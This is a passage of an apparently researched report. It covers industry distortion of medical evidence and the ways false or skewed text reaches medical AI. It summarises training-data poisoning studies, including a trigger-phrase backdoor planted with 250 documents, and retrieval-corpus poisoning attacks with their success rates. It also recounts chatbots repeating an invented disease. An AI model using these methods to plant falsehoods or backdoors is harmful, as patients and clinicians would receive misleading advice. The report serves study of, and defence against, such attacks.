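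Opioid companies used Porter and Jick's article directly. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched an archive of documents disclosed in opioid lawsuits. They found 3,666 documents that cited one or more of 15 articles, including Porter and Jick's, that the industry had used to support five inaccurate claims. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, gave its sales force a template letter for doctors who were worried about addiction. The letter cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had taken opioids. Some applications to the FDA listed the articles as references without discussing them in the text.

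People with nothing to sell then repeated the claims. In 2014 a network of clinicians who care for homeless people advised its members to rule out "pseudoaddiction" before diagnosing an opioid use disorder. Pseudoaddiction is the idea that a patient who seems addicted may really be in undertreated pain and need more opioids. It came from a 1989 report on a single patient. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed it by 2014. Only 18 of them added to the idea or questioned it, and none had tested it on patients. A doctor who saw the term in a guideline, a textbook and a training course might reasonably have thought it was well established.

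Leung and colleagues write that they "believe" the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears about addiction. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that "it's difficult to overstate the role of this letter". His claim is probably too strong, because citation counts measure what authors wrote, and an author who already favoured opioids would have looked for something to cite. Gupta and colleagues state that their method can't estimate any effect on prescribing, and the other 14 articles on their list make it harder to give one letter so much of the blame. It's much clearer that doctors received false reassurance. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The *New England Journal of Medicine* added an editor's note to the letter in 2017.

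### Practice Fusion: a drug company inside the patient's record

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records, and tens of thousands of healthcare providers used it. Drug companies supplied part of its income. They paid it to create alerts in its clinical decision support, the part of the software that gives clinicians information and recommendations while they treat patients. (Some AI tools for doctors now depend on a similar bargain, free to the user and paid for by drug advertising.)

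Practice Fusion accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as accurate when it settled criminal charges over one of these alerts. Its talks with an opioid maker began in 2013. One early idea was an alert to help doctors check for a history of substance abuse before starting long-term opioids, but the companies didn't pursue it. By March 2015 the opioid maker was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion was offering an alert based on the sales objectives of three extended-release opioids. These drugs act for longer than immediate-release tablets and carry a greater risk of overdose and death.

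Practice Fusion's pitch targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release ones. The company internally forecast a gain of 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, but kept that forecast out of the written proposal. "We'll walk the client through the ROI [return on investment]," one employee wrote.

The opioid maker's marketing staff helped design the alert. In January 2016 they proposed an edit that would let doctors record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, and the next draft listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing such drugs, approved the change. The contract, worth $959,700, took effect on 1 March and contained a promise to follow national guidelines and not to encourage use of the sponsor's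 products.

Two weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did prescribe an opioid, to start with an immediate-release one. Staff at both companies read the guideline while building the alert but left out its recommendations.

The alert went live on 6 July 2016. It first prompted the doctor to record a pain score. If the patient had scored at least four out of ten twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it then suggested a longer questionnaire. Finally, it prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options. Opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids, was listed as an equal option to physiotherapy, simple painkillers and referral to a specialist. Each option was defensible for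 some patients, but the menu was misleading because it left out the order in which to try them, which was the most useful part of the CDC's advice for a busy doctor.

The alert fired more than 230 million times before it ended in spring 2019, or about 230,000 times a day. In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told its client, the opioid maker, that 97,000 providers had seen the alert and that prescribing was shifting towards extended-release drugs. The presentation also showed that pain had fallen in 39% of patients on those drugs, the lowest share for any treatment compared, though doctors may have been giving them to the patients in the worst pain. A lawyer for the opioid maker attended, expressed reservations and considered pausing the program, but it ran for more than two more years.

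In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, only part of which was for the opioid alert. About $26 million was criminal fines and forfeiture for the opioid scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, which also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and allegedly false statements made to get the software certified. Practice Fusion made no admission about the other alerts or the certification statements, and no court ruled on them. The opioid maker turned out to be Purdue, which pleaded guilty that November. Its chairman admitted that one purpose of the alert was to raise sales, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

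There is no doubt about the payment, the purpose or the design. The effect on patients is less certain, although the evidence is better than for hormones or the 1980 letter. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But pain triggered the alert, so doctors who treated more pain would have seen the alert more often and prescribed more opioids even without it. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, a commentary on the case, puts the additional prescriptions in the tens of thousands, but that figure is not among the facts Practice Fusion admitted.

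Economists have since made a fairer comparison, using doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion years before the alert existed. They compared the change in these doctors' prescribing after the alert launched with the change among doctors on other software. The Practice Fusion doctors then prescribed long-acting opioids to more patients. Because this design removes steady differences between the two groups, it is the best evidence that the alert changed treatment.

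Practice Fusion may have been an exception. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* lists six software vendors that settled with the government, five of them over alleged kickbacks. Most of those alleged kickbacks involved promoting the vendors' own products, and only Practice Fusion's case was about influencing doctors to prescribe opioids. But the details of that case came from company emails, which few vendors ever have to give to prosecutors, so similar arrangements may have gone undetected.

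### When is a professional writer legitimate?

Medical writers have a reasonable defence. Many good researchers write slowly or badly, and some never write up their trials. A trained writer who knows what a trial report should contain can report the results sooner and more completely. Newspapers employ editors for much the same reason without being accused of fraud.

The *PLoS Medicine* editors accept part of this in *Ghostwriting*. They agree that writers can legitimately assist authors, but they object to any attempt to hide a writer and to any involvement beyond technical support such as copyediting. The second objection seems too strict. If researchers analyse their own data, decide what it means and hire someone to draft the article, a reader who knows about the arrangement loses nothing.

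Disclosure alone is too weak a test, however. The Study 329 article credited its writer with "editorial assistance", and readers would not have guessed from this that she had produced every draft. A better test is who controls the message. Help is legitimate when the named authors have the full data, settle the conclusions before anyone drafts them and can publish over the sponsor's objections, and when the article states who wrote it and who paid. A company such as DesignWrite could write every word of a paper and still meet these conditions. Wyeth's reviews fail nearly all of them.

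### Authorship rules and payment registers

Most leading journals follow the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise the article, and approve the final version. In 2013 the committee added that authors must agree to answer for the work as a whole.

These rules work against an academic who signs without reading, but they are weaker against the method Wyeth used. Bosch and colleagues point out that contributing to the drafting means little if the marketing messages were in the first draft before anyone had chosen an author, and that the author approves the article after the company does. Leiblum read her draft critically, insisted on numerous changes and approved the result, so she might well have qualified as an author. The rules cover what the named authors did, but not who chose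 the subject or what the company had decided the article should conclude.

Rules against ghostwriting are also hard to enforce, because an editor sees only the submitted manuscript. Former medical writers have described how agencies remove the names of the writer, the agency and the drug company from electronic files. The *PLoS Medicine* editors wanted journals to retract every paper that the Wyeth documents conclusively showed to be ghostwritten, and to ban authors who hide such help. But retraction can be very slow. One journal retracted a ghostwritten review of the weedkiller glyphosate 25 years after publishing it. Bosch and colleagues, one of them a practising lawyer, argued that injured patients should sue the academics who lend their names to ghostwritten papers. As of 2012, they knew of no case in which anyone had.

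Another approach is to disclose payments and let readers judge. A 2010 US law requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors, and the government has published the figures on a website called Open Payments since 2014. This would have helped most with opioids. Several people who wrote the articles that Gupta and colleagues studied consulted for, advised or received grants from opioid companies at some point. One had served as an expert witness for Purdue and didn't disclose it in a 2008 article that played down addiction. With a public register, a suspicious reader could have looked him up.

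A register of payments to doctors would have done less in the other two cases, because Wyeth paid DesignWrite and Purdue paid a software company. There is no evidence that Wyeth paid the academics for their articles. The register also doesn't cover the articles of the 1990s, which are still in the literature without any such label. Even a truthful disclosure can mislead. The breast cancer supplement named Wyeth as the source of an unrestricted grant, but readers had no way of knowing who had written it.

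The settlement with Practice Fusion also required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. This is probably the strongest of the safeguards, because someone outside the company checks the advice itself. But it depends on the company's cooperation. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, and hadn't replaced it when it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement, but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension (Department of Justice, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, 2022).

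All three routes worked because they delivered the company's message through a source doctors already trusted and concealed the company's involvement. A gynaecologist reading about progestins saw an academic's name. A family doctor worried about addiction saw a reference to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Another, writing up a patient with back pain, saw a prompt from the clinic's own software. Most would have been warier of the same advice from a sales representative. DesignWrite knew this, and in its correspondence with Wyeth it cited research showing "high clinician reliance on journal articles for credible product information".

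## Can false or skewed text in training data change a model's medical answers?

DesignWrite's reviews are still in the journals, so a developer who collects medical text for training will collect them too, along with whatever strangers have posted on the web. Experiments show that training on deliberately false articles can worsen a small model's medical answers. There is much less evidence about the effect of the slant that companies, authors and journals have left in genuine papers, although a model can learn that slant without a deliberate attack.

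### False articles in a training corpus

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment. Researchers at New York University replaced a small part of the Pile, a public corpus popular with developers, with medical misinformation, then trained models on it from scratch.

The researchers first traced where the Pile's medical content came from, using 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that the Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. Most came from PubMed's abstracts and from PubMed Central, an archive of free full papers. The team then sorted the Pile's 22 sources by how easily an outsider could have added false text to them. It rated PubMed, patents and Wikipedia as stable, because someone moderates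 them, and web crawls, GitHub and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable. According to a company blog post, Amplyfi's *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and LLMs*, 27.4% of the medical references came from vulnerable sources.

"Stable" here means only that outsiders can't easily add text to the source. The article on Study 329 appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so by this standard it would be among the safest text in the corpus.

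The team used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to generate the false articles. It trained seven models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 31 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the clean corpus. For each of the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. To find out how little false text would be enough to affect a model, the team then tested smaller shares of false articles about vaccines, down to 0.001%. At that level, about 2,000 false articles made up one million of the 100 billion tokens used to train a model with 4 billion parameters.

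These models could only continue a piece of text, not converse like a chatbot, so the team gave them openings such as a drug's name followed by "treatment", or a vaccine's name followed by "dangers". Reviewers read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each could harm a patient. Six of the ten vaccine openings concerned risks, side effects or safety, topics on which a model trained on vaccine misinformation would probably do worst.

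Models trained on larger shares of false text wrote harmful passages more often, both about the targeted topics and about medical topics the team had left alone. The smallest share that produced a significant rise was 0.001%. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the team's figure of a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at this share, and TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained false information. The 4.8% is probably in percentage points, which would mean a rise from roughly 2% to 7%. A relative rise of 4.8% would only be from about 6.7% to 7%, which is too small to detect in a few hundred passages.

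Even so, the result at 0.001% is fragile. Carew, a physician who summarised the experiment for colleagues, gives its P value as 0.038, so chance alone would produce a rise that large about four times in a hundred. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. The models were tiny by current standards. An article from NYU Langone, the team's own hospital, implies that the team corrupted GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but it trained only its own models. The experiment is good evidence that false text can have this effect on a small model, but only weak evidence about how much false text a large commercial model would need.

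### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice exams. The largest has 4,183 questions from medical entrance exams and covers more than 2,000 topics, so a model could be wrong about vaccines and lose hardly any marks. In another, the model answers a question about a research abstract it is given, which tests reading more than memory.

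Multiple-choice exams can also miss false statements, because the model only has to rate the right option above a few wrong ones. When it writes freely, it can produce a false statement that wasn't among the exam's options. Models this small also tend to score poorly on medical exams, so their scores have less room to drop. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) sensibly concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe. To find this kind of fault, a hospital would need to ask open-ended questions about particular treatments and have someone check the answers.

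### Checking answers against a graph

Alber and colleagues also built a checker for the models' output. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between two concepts, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into claims that each state one such link. A smaller model then matches the terms to the nearest ones in the graph, such as "lung carcinoma" for "lung cancer", and the checker looks for the link. If the link is missing, the checker treats the claim as false and its denial as true. For example, the graph has no "may treat" link between aspirin and hemorrhagic stroke, so the checker accepts the statement that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke.

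The checker caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, for a combined F1 score of 85.7%. These figures are high partly because so much of the test text was harmful. Together with the checker's overall accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages counted as harmful and that the checker also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If one passage in ten were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 15 of every 100 flags would be correct. A better model might trigger fewer false alarms by writing cleaner sentences, but a clinic could not assume that.

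New findings are harder for the checker to handle. Software had compiled its graph from PubMed papers, and the team trimmed it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links. On the day in June 2020 when UK clinical guidance adopted dexamethasone for COVID-19, a graph like this would have had no link between the drug and the disease, so the checker would have flagged correct advice as misinformation. A large medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health was a worse alternative. The team found that it captured only about 11% of true relations and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

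The checker can also pass disputed claims that are false. If published trials report that a drug works, a graph compiled from journals will probably contain that link, whatever the unpublished trials found. The links also don't record the size of an effect. "May treat depression" is true of all 12 antidepressants in Turner's 2008 comparison, so the checker would pass an answer that exaggerated their benefit by a third. It can catch the claim that a useless drug works, but most of the historical distortions were about how well a drug works, for whom and at what risk.

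### Why 250 documents is not a medical threshold

Nine months after the New York experiment, a much larger one suggested that poisoning needs even less text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They kept the number of planted documents fixed at 100, 250 or 500 while the clean data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. This tested researchers' general assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

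The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

The documents trained the model in only a very simple behavior, though. It produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. This is called a backdoor. An arbitrary trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so almost nothing else in the training data conflicts with the backdoor. The measles vaccine, by contrast, appears in a huge number of documents, most of them broadly correct, and a false article about it conflicts with those. A larger corpus contains more accurate documents about the vaccine, but still almost nothing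 that conflicts with the backdoor.

It's therefore unclear whether a false medical belief depends on the number of false documents or on their share of the text. Alber and colleagues assumed that the share matters when they estimated that an attack like theirs on LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. If the number matters, the 2,000 articles from their experiment might be enough. The ratio of false to true statements about the topic seems more likely to matter than either, which would make rare drugs and obscure diseases the easiest targets. Nobody appears to have tested this by planting the same medical falsehood in corpora of different sizes.

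Some writers have nevertheless applied this number to medical AI. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) states that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI systems regardless of dataset size. It gives a hypothetical example in which 250 altered images make a hospital's X-ray software miss lung cancers. The gibberish experiment doesn't show that the same number would make a model misread a scan or give false answers about a drug.

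### Later training and filtering

After this first stage of training, and before releasing the model, developers train it further on selected examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. This post-training might remove planted falsehoods, but the evidence is poor.

Alber and colleagues tried three remedies. They told a poisoned model to follow the best evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and trained another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. But the model they instructed had never learned to follow instructions, so it couldn't make much use of this one, and the retrieval test covered too few prompts to detect anything but a large improvement. The team calls these tests rudimentary.

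Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In one earlier experiment, a gibberish backdoor survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had installed them after the first stage of training. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training, where the number of bad examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

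Post-training can also introduce a slant. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 pairs of scenarios, each pair asking about the same situation from its good and bad side, and found that 14 models overrated the chance of good outcomes. When models were compared before and after post-training, Qwen's post-training reduced the bias in all five model pairs tested, while Llama's increased optimism in all four. None of this was about medicine, but it means that an overoptimistic answer about a drug could come from post-training rather than the medical literature.

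Filtering the data before training is the more obvious defence. Dropping every vulnerable source would remove about a quarter of the Pile's medical references, many of them accurate. This would keep out text planted by vandals but not research skewed by sponsors, because the journals would remain. Filters that judge each document on its content would have to check facts at scale, which Felipe and colleagues found difficult. We still lack a direct test, in which someone plants medical falsehoods in a corpus, runs a developer's normal filters, and trains a model on what remains.

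### Skew without an attacker

Most medical models begin as general ones. According to *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (2026), PMC-LLaMA, Meditron and BioMistral all started from a general model and were trained further, mainly on medical papers, with medical books or guidelines added for two of them. Their developers chose respectable sources, but a model can still learn something misleading from a genuine paper if the papers that would have balanced it are missing, hard to obtain or rarely repeated.

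Paywalls can skew training data, since developers often have only the abstract of a paywalled paper. *Ethical Considerations and Fundamental Principles of Large Language Models in Medical Education* (2024) notes that subscriptions also keep models from accessing Cochrane's reviews and UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. It wrongly includes PubMed, which is free to search. Cochrane's reviews and UpToDate weigh the evidence from different trials, so publishers' licences can leave a model with many individual claims and fewer careful appraisals of them, although some developers now pay for access.

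Authors are less likely to mention negative findings in the title or abstract than in the body of a paper. A model trained only on abstracts would have missed the separate results of the two failed antidepressant trials that were published only as a combined success.

Repetition probably matters more. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer questions more accurately when more of their training documents contain the answer. Developers remove exact duplicates, but they can't remove every restatement, and favourable results are often restated. A successful trial may appear in its own article, several reviews, press releases and patient websites, while a failed one may appear only in a regulator's file. DesignWrite's hormone articles and the hundreds of papers that cited Porter and Jick's letter repeated a favourable message. Each restatement would push a model's parameters in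 the same direction, but this is an inference from how training works, since nobody has traced these particular articles through a model.

The closest evidence is about what drugs treat and who must avoid them. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, took 574 drugs from a medical database and picked three indications (conditions the drug treats) and three contraindications (conditions that make it dangerous) for each. They searched for those conditions in text about the drug. They compared each drug's indications with its own contraindications so that famous drugs, which have longer articles, couldn't distort the result.

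| Text searched | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Full FDA labels (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

Wikipedia and PubMed mentioned benefits about twice as often as dangers. FDA labels, whose contents are set by law, mentioned both about equally, so obscurity alone can't explain why the other sources mentioned dangers less. Searching PubMed specifically for papers on adverse effects barely reduced the imbalance.

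The team then tested five versions of the Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest version to 49.8% for the largest, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size. When the team supplied a passage that stated the contraindication, three mid-sized models used it at least as well as a passage stating a benefit, so they could use warnings they were given but hadn't learned many of them in training.

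Rayeed and colleagues call this only a correlation because they couldn't see Qwen's training data. Missing text also doesn't fully explain the errors. Even when Wikipedia named the condition, the largest model got 84.2% of indications right but only 40.0% of contraindications, perhaps because articles put a drug's uses at the top and bury its warnings in long lists. Still, the models' errors closely follow this imbalance, which is an ordinary one with no attacker and possibly no commercial motive behind it.

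### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have compared the drug effects that models recall with regulators' complete data, which would show directly whether selective publication has affected what the models recall. Existing arguments rely on indirect estimates. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are actually true. For psychology, this is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan estimates that an automated research system could amplify such a gap 2.18 times. But that number is the product of three multipliers (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) that Chauhan chose after reading research on related biases, and none was measured in a working system.

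*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) proposes a test. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, show a model only what was known when each trial began, and ask how likely the trial was to succeed. Lee expects models to overrate the trials that failed, but hasn't run the test. A positive result would be hard to interpret because a model could remember the published outcome of an old trial, and a generally optimistic model would overrate failures even if its training data were balanced.

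Turner's antidepressant data offer a way around the second problem, because the journals exaggerated some drugs much more than others, by anything from 11% to 69%. A researcher could ask a model many times, in different words and without retrieval, how much better each drug does than placebo, and convert the answers to effect sizes. The researcher would then fit this line across the drugs:

model's figure − FDA's figure = a + b × (journals' figure − FDA's figure)

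Here *a* is a general tendency to overrate drugs, and *b* is the fraction of the journals' exaggeration that the model has absorbed. Suppose the model's answers average 0.41, the same as the journals, while the FDA's data average 0.31. The model could have copied the journals (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), or it could be adding 0.10 to every drug's figure (*a* = 0.10, *b* = 0). Both explanations give the same average, so telling them apart requires looking at the differences between drugs. Running the test before and after post-training would show which stage produced each effect.

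Turner's two comparisons cover only 16 drugs, so the researcher would need FDA reviews for other drug classes. Those reviews would also help because a model may have learned the corrected figures from Turner's famous 2008 article. Models could handle the best-known scandals best, so the test should include drugs whose missing trials nobody has written about.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about cause, which a training experiment could remove. A team could train two small models on the same corpus, including the antidepressant literature as published. One model would also get plain accounts of the missing trials, and the other would get an equal amount of neutral text. Any consistent difference in their answers about the drugs would come from the accounts of the missing trials. Alber and colleagues trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters for their experiment, so a university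 laboratory could run this one.

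## What happens when a system retrieves a false or one-sided document?

A false document can affect a model's answer without being in the training data. If the system looks documents up, a page published today can shape an answer tomorrow. The page's influence depends on several steps between the page and the answer, and the standard versions of those steps don't check whether the page is true.

### From index to answer

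Before anyone asks a question, software builds an index of the documents the system can retrieve. It splits each document into passages, often a few hundred characters long, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system that Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Factual Yet One-Sided* used 1,024 numbers per passage. The operator's choice of corpus matters most, because a document outside the index can't affect the answer. Splitting can also separate a claim from its limits. If "cut deaths by a third" ends up in one passage and "in ventilated patients" in the next, the system may retrieve only the first. That would distort the dexamethasone result even if the original document was accurate.

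The software converts each question into numbers in the same way and searches for the passages that match it most closely. Yang and colleagues' system returned 50 passages. The match is based on similarity of subject, so a false passage about a drug can match a question about that drug as closely as a true one.

Many systems then re-rank the results. A second, slower model scores each passage together with the question and moves the passages that answer it directly towards the top. This can demote a page that only shares vocabulary with the question, but it can also rank a false passage that states a definite answer above a careful study that doesn't.

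Next, the system passes only the top few passages to the model, five in Yang and colleagues' case, so a good study in sixth place has no influence on the answer. The model then writes the answer. It may discount a passage that conflicts with the others or with its training, or it may repeat what the passage says. If the operator instructs the model to answer only from the supplied passages, it has less room to contradict them.

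### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She had been teaching students how text from the web gets into language models and wanted a case they could trace from beginning to end. The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first in mid-March. It also published two papers, on 26 April and 6 May, on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review.

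Nobody who read the papers should have believed them. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised controlled trial "with an r-BS design". It lists three invented authors, led by Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". The trial exposed "fifty made-up individuals" to light described as blue, but its wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, are mostly green, yellow and red. It classified their skin types up to Z on a scale that has only six types. The funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery".

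The results section looks much more ordinary. Pigmentation rose by 15% in the exposed group and by less than 2% in the control group (P < 0.001). The abstract is also fairly ordinary. It mentions fifty participants but leaves out "made-up", and it concludes that blue light appears to cause the condition. An expert could notice the wavelengths and a couple of the odd skin types, but the plainest warnings come later. A system that split the paper into passages and retrieved only the abstract would have missed them.

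Chatbots soon repeated the claim. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an investigation by *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

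Getting chatbots to diagnose bixonimania from symptoms alone was harder. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies when she described red eyelids. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

That difference makes sense because many pages discuss red eyelids, and nearly all of them point to real conditions, while at first the only pages about bixonimania were the team's own. A search for the name could find nothing else, and re-ranking can't help when every candidate repeats the same falsehood. An invented word is therefore the easiest possible case for misleading a chatbot, and it's poor evidence that two blog posts and two preprints could change what chatbots tell people about measles vaccines.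 Rare diseases and newly approved drugs are more like the invented word, because there may be only a handful of documents about them, most from one company or research group.

### The joke enters a journal

On 27 November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, which doctors call periorbital melanosis (POM). In it, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", cited the hoax, and wrote that research on the mechanism was under way.

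Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease look more real to chatbots. She offers no measurement, but it's plausible, since a search for the disease's name would now return a journal article by apparently unconnected doctors. The article also entered PubMed Central, which the New York poisoning team had rated as hard for outsiders to tamper with. The sentence got in without any tampering, because three researchers cited a paper they evidently hadn't read closely and the journal's reviewers didn't catch it.

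*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), says the article contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, bixonimania, and that the authors disagreed with the decision. They had some grounds for complaint, because the measurements of their 250 patients didn't depend on the disease, but the editors said they no longer had confidence in the work. *Nature* reported on the hoax on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the made-up trial, nearly two years after posting it. Its statement on *Withdrawn* describes the content as "fabricated and non-authentic".

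Several chatbots began to give correct answers about bixonimania after the *Nature* report, but they may still be repeating the top search results, as they did in 2024. The invented disease now has a Wikipedia page and plenty of news coverage, so a search for its name shows that it was a hoax. A fairer test of whether chatbots have become better at spotting false claims would use another invented disease, kept in a private corpus, that no journalist had exposed.

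### Training or live search?

Osmanovic Thunström expected the posts to enter Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. She also points out that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. The case therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effects of training from those of retrieval.

The earliest answers probably came from live search rather than training data, because developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, and in April 2024 the first blog post was at most about six weeks old. The made-up trial can't have caused those answers, because the team didn't post it until May. Gemini probably didn't guess its answer from the name either, since nothing in "bixonimania" suggests blue light, although a user's question could have supplied that detail. Later answers could have come from either live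 search or training data.

A researcher could settle whether a false answer came from a retrieved page or from training by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off, and recording which pages it retrieved. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine describes such a test. The difference affects how hard the error is to fix, since a page is much easier to delete from an index than from a trained model.

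### Planted documents in a more realistic system

Laboratory studies avoid this uncertainty because researchers control the corpus. In an early experiment called PoisonedRAG, which Yang and colleagues summarise, researchers planted five false texts for each target question in a collection of millions of documents. The system then gave the planted answer 90% to 97% of the time.

A few documents can do this because they only need to outrank the few others that bear on the same question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured this ranking step separately in two public collections, one built around scientific claims and the other around questions on nutrition and health. For each question they added five targeted documents, or 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection.

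With a search method that combined keywords and meaning, at least one of the added documents reached the top ten for every scientific claim and for 91% of the health questions. For the scientific claims, the added documents took up half of the ten places on average. The top ten still included at least one relevant source for 55% of the claims, compared with 66% without the added documents. The relevant sources had mostly moved down the list, which matters a great deal if the system passes only the first few results to the model. These figures are for an attacker who knows the exact question in advance. Sung and colleagues didn't ask a model to write answers, so their results show only which documents it would have received.

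Many early experiments used simpler systems than companies do, searching whole documents and skipping re-ranking. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (June 2026), Nie, Li and colleagues ran three earlier attacks against six models on three sets of general-knowledge questions. With search alone, the attacks produced the planted answer for 84% to 96% of questions. When the system also split the documents into passages and re-ranked them, the range fell to between 12% and 37%.

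Splitting and re-ranking protect a system well only against attackers who haven't planned for them. Nie and colleagues also designed an attack with the full pipeline in mind, and it succeeded for 89% to 96% of questions. Four published defenses lowered its success rate only to between 65% and 86%.

These percentages may not apply to a medical tool, because the test questions had short, definite answers, unlike most questions about treatment, and the systems were weak, answering only 38% to 58% of questions correctly even without an attack. A model with good knowledge of a subject and several good sources to draw on might be harder to mislead. But a misleading review article doesn't need this engineering. DesignWrite's article on progestins and breast cancer was a fluent, direct answer to a question doctors were asking, and re-ranking software favors that kind of text.

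### True documents that all lean one way

Most of the material that misled doctors was real and was not designed to fool a search engine. The antidepressant trials published in journals were real, for example, but the collection was one-sided. The closest laboratory equivalent is the experiment that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, in which every added document was factual.

The study used 210 contested questions, five on each of 42 topics, from ProCon, a public collection of arguments about controversial issues. Most were about policy and technology rather than medicine, although one topic was whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. About 52,000 documents were available for retrieval, including ProCon's arguments for and against each position.

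The team then had a language model write extra passages, typically 66 words long, that were based on real sources but argued only one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 passages and, after discussing the doubtful ones, concluded that the sources supported every checkable claim and that each passage was clearly one-sided.

In half of the test collections, the added passages all supported the position in question, and in the other half they all opposed it. Each topic received two, four, five or seven of these passages. On average, they made up 6.4% to 18.9% of the arguments on a topic and well under 1% of the whole collection.

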